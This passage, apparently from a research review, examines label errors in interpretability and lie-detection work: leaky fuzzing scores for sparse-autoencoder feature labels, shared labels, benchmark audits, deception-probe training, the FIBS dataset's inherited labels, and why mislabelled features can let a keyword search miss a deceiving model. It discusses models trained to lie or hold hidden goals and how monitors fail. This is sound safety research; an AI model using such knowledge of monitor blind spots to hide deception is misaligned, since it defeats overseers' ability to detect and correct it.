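Li and colleagues also scored both sets of labels by simulation, which tests them against the feature's real activations instead of treating the reference labels as correct. The explainer's labels scored about 0.45 and Neuronpedia's 0.43. This is better evidence that the explainer can outdo its training labels, because a wrong label should predict the activations poorly even if other labelers use it too. But the difference is small, and they had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may have learned to interpret some phrases the way that label set uses them.

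### Which errors a model learns

In both fields, a model has corrected errors in its training labels, and the enzyme check contains probable examples of a model repeating them. Which of these happens depends largely on how the errors are distributed. If a few malate dehydrogenases have the wrong label and thousands have the right one, the network will mostly learn the right one and can then identify the exceptions. P93052 and the "rather than" feature both look like such isolated mistakes.

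When label errors are consistent, however, a network can learn them. One trained on the mandelate racemase records that Schnoes and colleagues found to be mostly wrong would repeat the wrong label, and the held-out test would count it as correct. Something similar may have happened with YciO. Its closest relative in the training data was labeled with TsaC's function. If that relative was really another YciO, a pipeline had already made the mistake that the network then repeated. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues do not identify the sequence.

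Feature labels can have consistent errors too. If the labelling model regularly names the topic of a text when the feature responds to a particular word, an explainer trained on its labels will learn to make the same error.

Neither explainer study measured how often outputs repeat wrong labels. Li and colleagues examined outputs that scored zero, but an output that repeats a wrong label scores high. To measure the frequency, someone would have to compare a random sample of the matching labels with the texts, the same kind of reading that Meng and colleagues did for 200 features.

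Newer enzyme studies reduce part of the problem by testing on later data. *Domain-aware enzyme classification via multiple instance learning* tests on 987 enzymes that entered UniProt between May 2022 and October 2025. None were in the training set, so a model can't have memorised their labels. But the labels still come from UniProt, and if any were assigned by similarity to older records, a mistake in those records can appear in both the training and test data.

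Correcting a label does not correct a model that has already learned from it. HiFi-NN is a partial exception because it looks up the nearest enzymes in a reference set each time it makes a prediction. Ayres and colleagues can improve its results by enlarging that set without retraining the network, and replacing a wrong label there should also change the predictions that depend on it. In DeepECtransformer or SAEVerbalizer, the effect of a single label is spread across the network's weights, and removing it generally means training again. Developers can help by recording which version of the labels they used. Kim and colleagues gave the UniProt release for DeepECtransformer, so de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues could work out that about 105 of the predicted EC numbers were already in UniProt before the network was trained.

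## Label scores that a rule can earn without reading the label

Nobody can check millions of feature labels by hand, so users rely on explanation scores to tell good labels from bad. Researchers also use the scores to compare dictionaries and labelling methods. In October 2026, Chen found that a simple rule does better on Neuronpedia's stored tests than the language models that took them, even though the rule uses neither the label nor the words of the text.

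### How a fuzzing item is built

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label. Most of the tests that Chen examined use 25 excerpts per feature: 20 on which the feature is active and five on which it is silent. The program prepares them in four steps:

1. For an active excerpt, it finds the token on which the feature is strongest and cuts out 17 tokens with that one in the middle, in ninth place.
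2. It marks every token on which the feature reaches at least 30 percent of its highest strength in the excerpt. The ninth token therefore almost always has a mark.
3. For a silent excerpt, it chooses the number of marks by taking the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts and rounding up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which step 2 leaves unmarked, so silent excerpts end up with more marks (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9).
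4. It places those marks at random, but restarts the random number generator from the same value each time. The marks land in the same places in every silent excerpt, and hardly ever on the ninth token.

For a feature that responds to "tight end", an active excerpt might have "end" in ninth place and marks on both "tight" and "end". A silent excerpt might have four marks scattered over unrelated words. Someone who knew no English could soon learn to sort the excerpts by looking at the marks.

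### Two rules that ignore the label

Neuronpedia stores 1,001 runs in which language models scored the labels of Chen's 500 features from Bloom's layer-8 dictionary for GPT-2 small. In 91.3 percent of the active excerpts, the feature was strongest on the centre token. The table gives the balanced accuracy of two rules and of the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active excerpts that get a "yes" and the share of silent excerpts that get a "no", so guessing gives 0.5.

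| Scorer | Uses the label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | No | 0.979 |
| "Yes" if the number of marks differs from the number on silent excerpts | No | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.812 |
| All stored runs by language models | Yes | 0.838 |

A short calculation shows how much of the answer the marks contain. If a rule answers "yes" to a share p₊ of the active excerpts and a share p₋ of the silent ones, its balanced accuracy is

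$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_+ + 1 - p_-\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (p_+ - p_-)\right)$$

For a rule that uses only the marks, the gap between p₊ and p₋ cannot be larger than the total variation distance (TV) between the marks on active excerpts and those on silent ones. This gives the bound

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}\right)$$

TV is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both kinds of excerpt, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. The centre rule's score of 0.979 requires a gap of 0.958, so TV must average at least 0.958, which is close to its maximum. The language models' score of 0.838 corresponds to a gap of only 0.676. If TV were 0, any rule limited to the marks would score 0.5, and a scorer could do better only by using the words.

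A score of 0.84 on these excerpts is weak evidence that a label is excellent, because a rule that ignores the label scores 0.98. The label may still be excellent.

### Whether the language models used the marks

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code and had to infer which version of the code had produced the runs. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks on silent excerpts. If those positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880, which is still above the language models' average, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its result is safer.

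A rule's high score also doesn't prove that the language models followed the same rule. Only excerpts where the centre mark points to the wrong answer can show whether they did, and the first 50 features had 16 of these for each of the three models. In 11 of them, the feature was active but the centre token was unmarked, and each model still accepted nine or ten. In the other five, the feature was inactive but the centre token was marked, and all three models rejected every one. A model that relied on the centre mark would have got all 16 wrong, so this is some evidence that the models didn't rely on it, though from very few excerpts.

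The number of marks is harder to rule out. Features on which the counting rule did well also tended to get higher scores from the language models, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The models may have used the number, or features that respond sharply to a few tokens may be easier to judge.

Most users will care more about whether the flaw changes which features look well labelled. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 49 features by simulation, once on Neuronpedia's excerpts and once on ordinary web text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on the web text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The two sets also differed in length and in their share of silent excerpts, so the centring may explain only part of the drop.

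The order of the features changed much less. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. It was lower, at 0.51, between Jev's scores on the stored excerpts and the scores of a rule that always predicts activity on the centre token. By the criterion Chen had fixed in advance, the test did not show that centring reorders features, but it could have missed a moderate effect. On made-up rankings, it detected reordering every time only when centring supplied at least 70 percent of the score.

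On the web text, Jev's score dropped from 0.331 with the right label to 0.013 with another feature's label. Simulation scores can therefore depend on the label when the excerpts don't reveal the answer.

Training a scorer on the stored excerpts is riskier than testing one on them. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens a feature is active on, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of what the first version learned from the excerpts evidently had nothing to do with labels. On the web text, the score of the version trained with labels fell to 0.193.

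### One program and its descendants

EleutherAI published the scoring code in 2024 as sae-auto-interp and later developed it into delphi. Neuronpedia's server still runs a fork of the older program, a separate copy that does not automatically receive delphi's changes. Neuronpedia's description of the score, *eleuther_fuzz*, links to sae-auto-interp and states that silent excerpts have random tokens highlighted "with the same proportion" as active ones. In the runs that Chen rebuilt, silent excerpts had nearly twice as many highlights as active ones, so a user who checked the description would have been misled.

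The giveaway differs between versions. The table shows the best score that Chen found for a rule limited to the marks.

| Code and setting | Excerpts | What gives the answer away | Best rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 17 tokens, centred | Centre mark and number of marks | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, newer runs for Gemma 2 2B | 127 tokens, not centred | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
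| delphi, default | 32 tokens, not centred | A fixed mark on silent excerpts, and number of marks | 0.978 | Not tested |
| delphi, centred | 32 tokens, centred | Another fixed mark, and number of marks | 0.994 | Not tested |

The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. Chen chose the rule for centred delphi after looking at the data, which makes its 0.994 somewhat optimistic.

In delphi, every silent excerpt has a mark on the 25th token, but only 4.3 percent of active excerpts do. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that token is unmarked is therefore right for 95.7 percent of active excerpts and all silent ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Switching on the setting that should centre the excerpts instead leaves them uncentred. Because the setting is on by default, this mistake happens to remove the centring problem.

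Chen found another flaw in delphi while reproducing its sampling. For each feature, the labelling model had already used ten of the 50 test excerpts to write the label. DeepECtransformer's predictions had a similar overlap with its training data.

Detection, the method in delphi's standard example, avoids the problem because it shows no marks. But many published scores come from fuzzing, and fixing delphi would not correct Neuronpedia's fork or the runs already stored there.

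The same kind of mistake is possible without this code. OpenAI's 2023 release of neuron labels for GPT-2 XL lists each neuron's five most active texts first. A rule that predicts activity on those five texts and nowhere else scores 0.227 by simulation, while GPT-4's published predictions score 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have exploited it.

Chen proposes giving each silent excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen active excerpt for the same feature. TV would then be 0 on average, and no rule based on marks alone could beat guessing. This follows mathematically, but nobody has yet built such a test set. Publishing the language model's score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label would be easier and would also work for existing data. Scoring each feature again with another feature's label would show more directly whether the label matters,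 but would take about twice the compute.

### One label on 101 features

Even a scorer that uses the label properly can give a high score to a label that fits many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features from 18 layers.

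Suppose one feature is active on texts about chess openings, another on texts about chess endgames, and both have the label "chess". To score the openings feature by detection, the program mixes 50 texts about openings with 50 random texts. The scorer accepts all the openings texts because they are about chess, and rejects nearly all the random ones because they are not. The label gets a nearly perfect score, and does just as well for the endgames feature. Neither test includes texts that activate the other feature, so the label loses no points for failing to distinguish the two.

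McCann proves the narrower point that any detection score must be the same for two features if they have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts. This result is of limited use, since no label could separate the features on those texts. Pairs like the two chess features matter more in practice, because a better label exists and the score gives no reason to look for it.

A shared label isn't necessarily wrong. The superfamily names that Schnoes and colleagues recommended for uncertain enzymes would also give many proteins the same annotation. A shared label becomes misleading when a researcher switches off one feature and reports the effect of "the plural nouns feature", as if there were only one. The labelers sometimes noted that one such feature was active in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages, but a reader who sees only the label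 misses these differences.

The 82 percent probably doesn't apply to feature dictionaries in general. The 15 most common labels all concern nouns, verbs, subjects or pronouns, so the sample is heavy on grammar. Some of the repeats may also be harmless, for example if a model carries the same information through several layers. The paper's separate totals for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747 rather than 722, and the single duplicate McCann mentions doesn't account for the difference.

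McCann expects machine-made labels to collide even more often but did not test this. Exact repeats could be rarer, because a language model can describe the same pattern in many different words. Counting exact repeats would then understate how many labels mean the same thing.

McCann proposes detecting the problem by comparing each feature with others that are active on similar texts. The scorer gets the label and two texts, one that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and judges which text the label fits better. "Chess" would score about 0.5 on such pairs, and "chess openings" close to 1. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, this takes 32 comparisons per feature, which is a lot of computation for a whole dictionary.

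An alternative that takes almost no extra computation is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. That would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101, but a labelling model could avoid the penalty by varying its wording. The paper does not test either score with a language model.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address the same weakness by choosing silent texts that are similar to the active ones but do not activate the feature. In the chess example, some of these would probably be about endgames, and the label "chess" would wrongly accept them. Ma et al. report that this kind of test exposes labels that are too broad.

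### Features of models that have learned nothing

Explanation scores also can't show whether a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with weights replaced by random numbers. They labelled 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

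A control experiment gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word never had the same input twice. Scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore depend on some kind of order in the activations, but a random model's activations have enough of it to score well.

The likely reason is that a random model still turns every occurrence of a word, such as "Tuesday", into similar activations, and a dictionary can learn a feature for them. The label "the word Tuesday" would then be accurate and deserve its high score. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features of random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while features of later layers in trained models responded to a wider range. So the labels may well be right, but their scores don't prove that the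 model has learned the concepts they name.

The control also bears on Chen's finding, because Heap and colleagues ran their tests with delphi. The language model scored close to chance on the control's meaningless features. If their version of delphi placed marks the way the current one does, a model that relied on the marks should have scored well on those features, so the result is indirect evidence that language models do not exploit the marks much.

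### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary. They labelled 200 features per dictionary and tested each label by detection, on 50 texts where the feature was active and 50 where it was silent. In the version that did best, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. Its labels scored 0.88 on average (the paper's abstract gives 0.87), compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. It scored 0.73 at changing single facts in the model's output, compared with 0.72 for the normal dictionary.

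This version was less random than it sounds, because training could still change each direction a lot. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting direction. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes.

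The version with a random, frozen encoder is the stricter test for labels. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, so the label scores did distinguish it from a normal dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the dictionaries themselves, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others, and trained four common types of dictionary on those activations. The dictionaries accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known directions, nearly all among the most frequent. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the directions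 that produced them.

### An audit of SAEBench

Many researchers compare dictionaries with a suite of tests called SAEBench, which includes an explanation score based on detection. *SAEBench* (2025) warned that such scores often do not clearly distinguish one type of dictionary from another. Chanin (2026), a co-author of *SAEBench*, audited six of the suite's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

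Repeating the explanation score on the same Gemma dictionary, with 1,000 features and different random choices each time, gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. A difference of less than 0.016 between two single runs could therefore be due to chance. With 200 features, the number that Korznikov and colleagues used, the standard deviation rose to 0.010, so their gap between 0.88 and 0.90 may also be due to chance.

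Chanin then deliberately damaged a dictionary. The table shows the explanation score and the score on RAVEL, a test of whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explanation score | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled between features | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling gave each feature another feature's direction but did not change when it was active. The explanation score stayed the same because it depends only on when features are active. A researcher who picked a feature by its label and added its direction to the model's activations would get an unrelated effect, and would not be able to tell this from the label's high score. The score of 0.694 for random weights is also a useful reference point, since a reader might otherwise think a score of 0.7 means a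 dictionary is mediocre but meaningful.

Chanin recommends dropping two other measures because they did so badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing a few features harms the recognition of one profession more than others. When the test removed 50 or more features, dictionaries scored worse the longer they had trained. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from confusing attributes such as profession and gender. On artificial data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin could not test the explanation score on a perfect dictionary in this way, because artificial activations have no text to label. It is still unknown how closely that score tracks a dictionary's true quality.

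SAEBench already contains a better measure, sae-probes, which its maintainers added after publication. It tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, and uses 113 datasets, up from five in the original version. It was the most reliable measure in the audit, but was still less reliable for distinguishing similar dictionaries. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence, and the explanation score was not one of them. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, two come from sae-probes and one comes from RAVEL.

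Comparing explanation scores from different papers is harder still. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the scoring procedure for two language models and found that the scores do not reflect stable properties of the features. According to Chen, they found that settings such as the text collection and the choice of examples affected the scores more than the type of dictionary did. Two groups that report scores of 0.85 and 0.80 may therefore have equally good labels but different settings.

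## Deception datasets rebuilt from older datasets

Researchers need many texts labeled "honest" or "deceptive" to train a probe that detects lying from a model's activations. Writing and checking these texts is slow, so researchers often build new datasets from old ones and base the new labels partly on the old labels.

### How a probe learns from labelled texts

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a common method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They took about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and gave each to Gemma 2 9B as if the model had written it, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the statement's tokens, leaving out the last five so that the probe could not learn whether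 the statement turned out to be true.

Each average is a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from a list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts labeled deceptive and close to 0 for the others. The probe will use anything that separates the two groups. If most of the deceptive texts involve playing a character and the honest ones don't, the probe may end up detecting role-play.

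Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in their AUC, while the choice of statements explained only 2.5 percent. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. With the standard instructions, the average AUC over ten test datasets was 0.69. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models a motive to misrepresent facts, it was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

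The best single pair of instructions raised the average only to 0.72, while using the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.80. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception comes in different kinds and that one probe will not detect them all. The 0.80 is biased upward because they chose each pair after seeing its score on the same dataset. In their tests on artificial data, though, probes matched to a known kind of deception often beat the standard probe.

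### Whether the model believes what the label assumes

Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. The same false statement can therefore be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways such labels can go wrong. In one MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Its denial is dishonest by MASK's rules. But the reply reads like a novel, even describing the agent's posture as "ramrod straight", so the model may have been writing fiction without trying to deceive anyone.

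Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. But after MASK's prompts, a single request to stop role-playing almost always got Gemini to give its real identity. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen instruction may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is an error, not a lie.

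*Sam Marks's Shortform* agrees that these problems have slowed progress but is more optimistic. It argues that for many factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them. They can then study statements that the model believes to be false, without having to settle whether it meant to deceive anyone.

### What went into FIBS

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. Its dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), was released in October 2026 and has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false. The dataset mainly uses falsehoods that contradict the transcript itself or a well-known fact, so that one label can serve for many models without the need to measure each model's beliefs.

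Nineteen of the families, which contain 76 percent of the rows, consist mostly of conversations from existing datasets with a follow-up question and a reply added at the end. The new label applies only to the added reply. For six of these families, the table shows how Hollinsworth and colleagues decided whether the earlier reply was honest or deceptive.

| Family | Rows | Basis for the old label |
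|---|---|---|
| MASK | 8,000 | The reply is MASK's true statement, or that statement with its main claim reversed or its number changed |
| Harm pressure | 8,000 | The reply agrees or conflicts with what the model answered without pressure |
| UltraChat | 8,000 | All replies count as honest, without a check |
| Lies v2 | 6,760 | A flag in the source dataset |
| TruthfulQA | 4,804 | The reply is on the source's list of right or wrong answers |
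| Self-knowledge | 3,304 | The reply is or isn't the option that Gemma 27B chose |

Some of these labels fit one model better than another. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried 40 of them on Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models they probed, and it answered five incorrectly. If it believes those misconceptions, it is not lying when it repeats them. The self-knowledge questions are about a model's own design and training, so Gemma's answers may be wrong for Qwen. Gemma's choices matched the original answer key only 69 percent of the time.

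MASK had a safeguard against this. According to Scale Labs, each example includes three prompts to find out what the model believes. FIBS reuses MASK's scenarios and facts but labels the replies by the facts alone. This is reasonable when the scenario states the fact, but riskier when the model has to know it already.

The same material can also enter a dataset by more than one route. About a sixth of the Lies v2 rows reuse MASK prompts, so FIBS includes MASK material at least twice. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies, supplies the harm pressure family and another family of almost the same size.

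Such overlaps are easy to miss. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on statements from a 2023 dataset by Azaria and Mitchell, and they describe their test data as entirely separate. But one of their test sets was the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trace the statements in that part to Azaria and Mitchell too. Some statements may have been in both the training and test data. This probably did little harm, since the choice of statements hardly affected the probes.

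### How one old label decides several new ones

A program makes the new rows by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?" and then a reply. About a third of the replies are fixed text. Many of these are true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so the old label determines the new one. If the old label is wrong, both versions of the reply get the wrong label.

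| Old label | Added reply | New label | Right label if the old one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | Falsehood | No falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." | No falsehood | Falsehood |
| Honest | "Yes, I was being straight with you." | No falsehood | Falsehood |
| Honest | "No, my response contained inaccuracies." | Falsehood | No falsehood |

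The simplest family, Simple Lies, has 4,204 rows built from 612 short statements, or about seven rows per statement. A single true statement wrongly listed as false could therefore cause errors in about seven rows. Other rows are unaffected because their questions don't depend on the old label. For example, whether the earlier reply mentioned a certain name depends only on the words in the transcript.

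A language model writes most of the remaining replies, often under a hidden instruction to lie or to admit an earlier lie. Judge models then check the result. One judge receives the old label, which marks the earlier reply as deceptive or not, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict. Another receives only the transcript, so it may catch the mistake.

One example that Hollinsworth and colleagues print from Liars' Bench seems to contain an error that was missed. A passage explains that the winner of a golf tournament must return the trophy, the Claret Jug, but keeps a replica. Asked whether the winner gets to keep the jug, the model answers "True", and the old label counts this as deceptive. The follow-up asks for evidence, and the added reply argues that keeping a replica supports "True". FIBS labels this reply as containing no falsehood, although replies in this group were supposed to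 take back the earlier claim.

The old label is doubtful too. The model that gave the first answer had been trained to answer wrongly only after certain triggers, such as a male first name, and this question came from "Mary". So the answer may have been an ordinary mistake, or based on a defensible reading of the question.

### The label audit

Hollinsworth and colleagues checked the labels far more thoroughly than most dataset builders do. They generated 455,899 rows and had four inexpensive judge models apply written rules to them. They kept a row only if all four models agreed with its label, which left 208,145. They then balanced the families and labels, and removed differences in length that a probe could have used as a shortcut.

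To measure the remaining errors, they had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, read a fresh random sample from each family. A family passed if the sample showed with high confidence that Fable would reject at most 5 percent of its labels. Because they tested so many families, they lowered the permitted chance of wrongly passing one from 5 percent to 0.05/29, or about 0.17 percent. If no errors turn up, the sample size n has to satisfy

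$$0.95^{\,n} \le \frac{0.05}{29}$$

which means at least 125 rows. A sample with errors has to be larger.

Every family passed except DolusChat, where Fable rejected five of 299 labels, one more than the test allowed. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed those five rows, but if the rest of the family has the same error rate, more than 100 wrong labels remain among its 8,000 rows. They estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, or about 1,200 rows, with a 95 percent interval of 0.57 to 0.99 percent.

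The 0.74 percent figure measures how often Fable disagrees with the labels. If Fable and the filter judges misread the same kind of text, the audit will count a wrong label as right. The rules also favor Fable's judgments, because after a first round Hollinsworth and colleagues settled several ambiguities the way Fable had. They used GLM-5.3 for rows that Fable's safety filters blocked, and a cheaper version of that model had been one of the four filter judges.

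Some evidence suggests that judge models can agree with one another and still disagree with a person. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges on game transcripts. Each judge agreed with the majority at least 95 percent of the time, but the majority agreed with a human annotator on only six of ten transcripts. Ten transcripts and one annotator are too few to show who was right. Still, FIBS has 20,110 rows from games, so a human check there would be useful. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of mislabelled test data, had five people look at each suspicious label.

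A more basic limit is that the audit tests whether a statement is false, not whether the model believes it is. The judge's instructions are to "judge assertions, not motives". One family uses questions from the American medical licensing exam, with a wrong option as the deceptive answer. Fable can confirm that the option is wrong, but a weaker model may not know that. The label is then wrong for that model, and agreement among judges doesn't correct it.

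Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, dealt with this problem in one of their test sets by using only trivia questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This filtering has to be repeated for every model, which FIBS was designed to avoid.

### Faults in the earlier datasets

Some of the older datasets have known problems, including several that their creators reported. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that an outside validator chose different labels on 7 of 100 questions, though some of these disagreements were probably differences of interpretation.

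Hopkins and colleagues had more trouble with their labels. They first relied on simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer after a user disagreed. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25 percent of the labels changed. In the category they call self-sycophancy, where a model judges a text more kindly because it seems to be its own, 46 percent of the labels were unstable. Many of the changed answers may have been random variation. They used the revised labels in their main experiments but write that they find even these hard to trust. Lies v2 also has a self-sycophancy category, but its transcripts come from a different model.

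In the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench, a user asks a question about, for example, viruses and announces a plan to build a bioweapon. If the model gives a wrong answer to a question it can normally answer, the benchmark labels the response "deceptive". Smith and colleagues, who did not build the benchmark, found problems with this part when they tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B. The model often gave the wrong multiple-choice letter and then told the user it was deliberately disrupting the plan, which is hardly an attempt to deceive.

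Liars' Bench later made the prompts less heavy-handed, but Cooney and colleagues still reported label noise in harm pressure in June 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't give a version number for the harm pressure data in FIBS. They kept only cases where at least two models agreed on the label, which should have removed some of the noise. They also deleted the user's threat from 5,022 of the 8,000 rows, so a reader can't see why the model might have lied in those rows.

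The simplest error was in a file that Marks and colleagues had shared for training models. It was supposed to contain honest replies, but every reply in it was dishonest. Marks announced the mistake and thanked the person who had found it. A reader soon noticed that the replacement file paired the replies with questions from another file, and the team corrected it again. The team believes its own experiments used the right data. Anyone who had already downloaded the original file would have needed to see the announcement to learn of the mistake.

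Models trained to lie can also be poor test cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found little evidence that most believed the opposite of what they said. Many of these models were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which even before this training falsely confessed to things like hidden goals on 17 to 27 percent of questions in three datasets. A confession from a version trained to have a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

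These corrections and warnings all concern the datasets, and none is known to have led to a notice on a paper that had used the data. At least two papers received such notices after the cancer microbiome retraction. The data continue to spread. For a lie-detection contest in July 2026, EleutherAI assembled a test collection that also draws on Liars' Bench and TruthfulQA. A probe trained on FIBS and tested on that collection could be tested against the same wrong labels it was trained on, like the enzyme predictors tested against their own training labels.

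### What wrong labels do to a false-positive rate

An error rate of 0.74 percent is low for a dataset of this kind and would make little difference to most measurements, but it matters a great deal when measuring a probe's false-positive rate, the share of honest texts it flags as deceptive. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a company monitoring a million honest replies a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily, so it needs to measure very low rates accurately.

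Suppose a probe has a true false-positive rate f of 0.1 percent and a recall r of 90 percent, meaning that it catches 90 percent of deceptive texts. Suppose also that a share m of the "honest" test examples, 0.74 percent, are really deceptive. (The audit's figure covers both labels together, so the share among honest examples could be different.) The measured rate is then

$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1 - m)\,f + m\,r = 0.9926 \times 0.001 + 0.0074 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0077$$

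or about 0.77 percent, nearly eight times the true rate. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 examples with the honest label.

| | Examples | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Really honest | 9,926 | 10 |
| Really deceptive | 74 | 67 |
| Total | 10,000 | 77 |

Most of the apparent false alarms are correct detections. The test also can't distinguish a good probe from a much better one. If the true rate fell to 0.01 percent, the measured rate would fall only to 0.68 percent. Subtracting the expected label errors doesn't solve this, because their number is too uncertain. Given a measured rate of 0.77 percent and the audit's interval for m, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.26 percent.

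Recall is much less sensitive to labeling errors. If 0.74 percent of the "deceptive" examples were actually honest, the measured recall would be 89.3 percent instead of 90 percent.

This calculation assumes that the probe judges the mislabelled texts correctly. If it has learned the same mistakes, the test will count them as correct. At a measured rate as low as 0.77 percent, the probe flags only 77 of every 10,000 honest examples. A person could read them all, but that would not reveal the mistakes the probe has learned.

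## Records and checks for artifacts that safety claims depend on

Suppose a developer reports that a model did not deceive anyone during a task, because "no deception feature was active". The claim depends on several things that its readers can't see:

- the version of the model that did the task
- the dictionary, which may come from a different version
- the labels, and the scores that made them seem trustworthy
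- the search that picked out the deception features, such as a keyword search for "deception" among the labels

A fault in any of these can make a deceptive model look honest.

### How often a search would miss every feature

Suppose three features in the dictionary are always active when the model deceives someone, and each has a 50 percent chance of carrying a wrong label that hides it from the search. The audit by Meng and colleagues showed that this rate is realistic for some dictionaries. If the errors are independent, the search has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of missing all three features.

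The errors may instead share a cause. For example, a labelling model might always describe the topic of a text and leave out that someone in it is lying. All three labels would then be right or wrong together, and the search would miss all three features 50 percent of the time. This is the highest possible rate, because the search can't miss all three more often than it misses any one of them.

For cases in between, let c be the probability that a shared cause decides all the labels at once. With n features, the probability of missing them all is

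$$P = c\,p + (1-c)\,p^{\,n}$$

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Searching with extra features helps a lot if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the errors share a cause. If there was a 10 percent chance of deception before the search, and the search never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance to 1.4 percent with independent errors but only to 5.3 percent with a shared cause.

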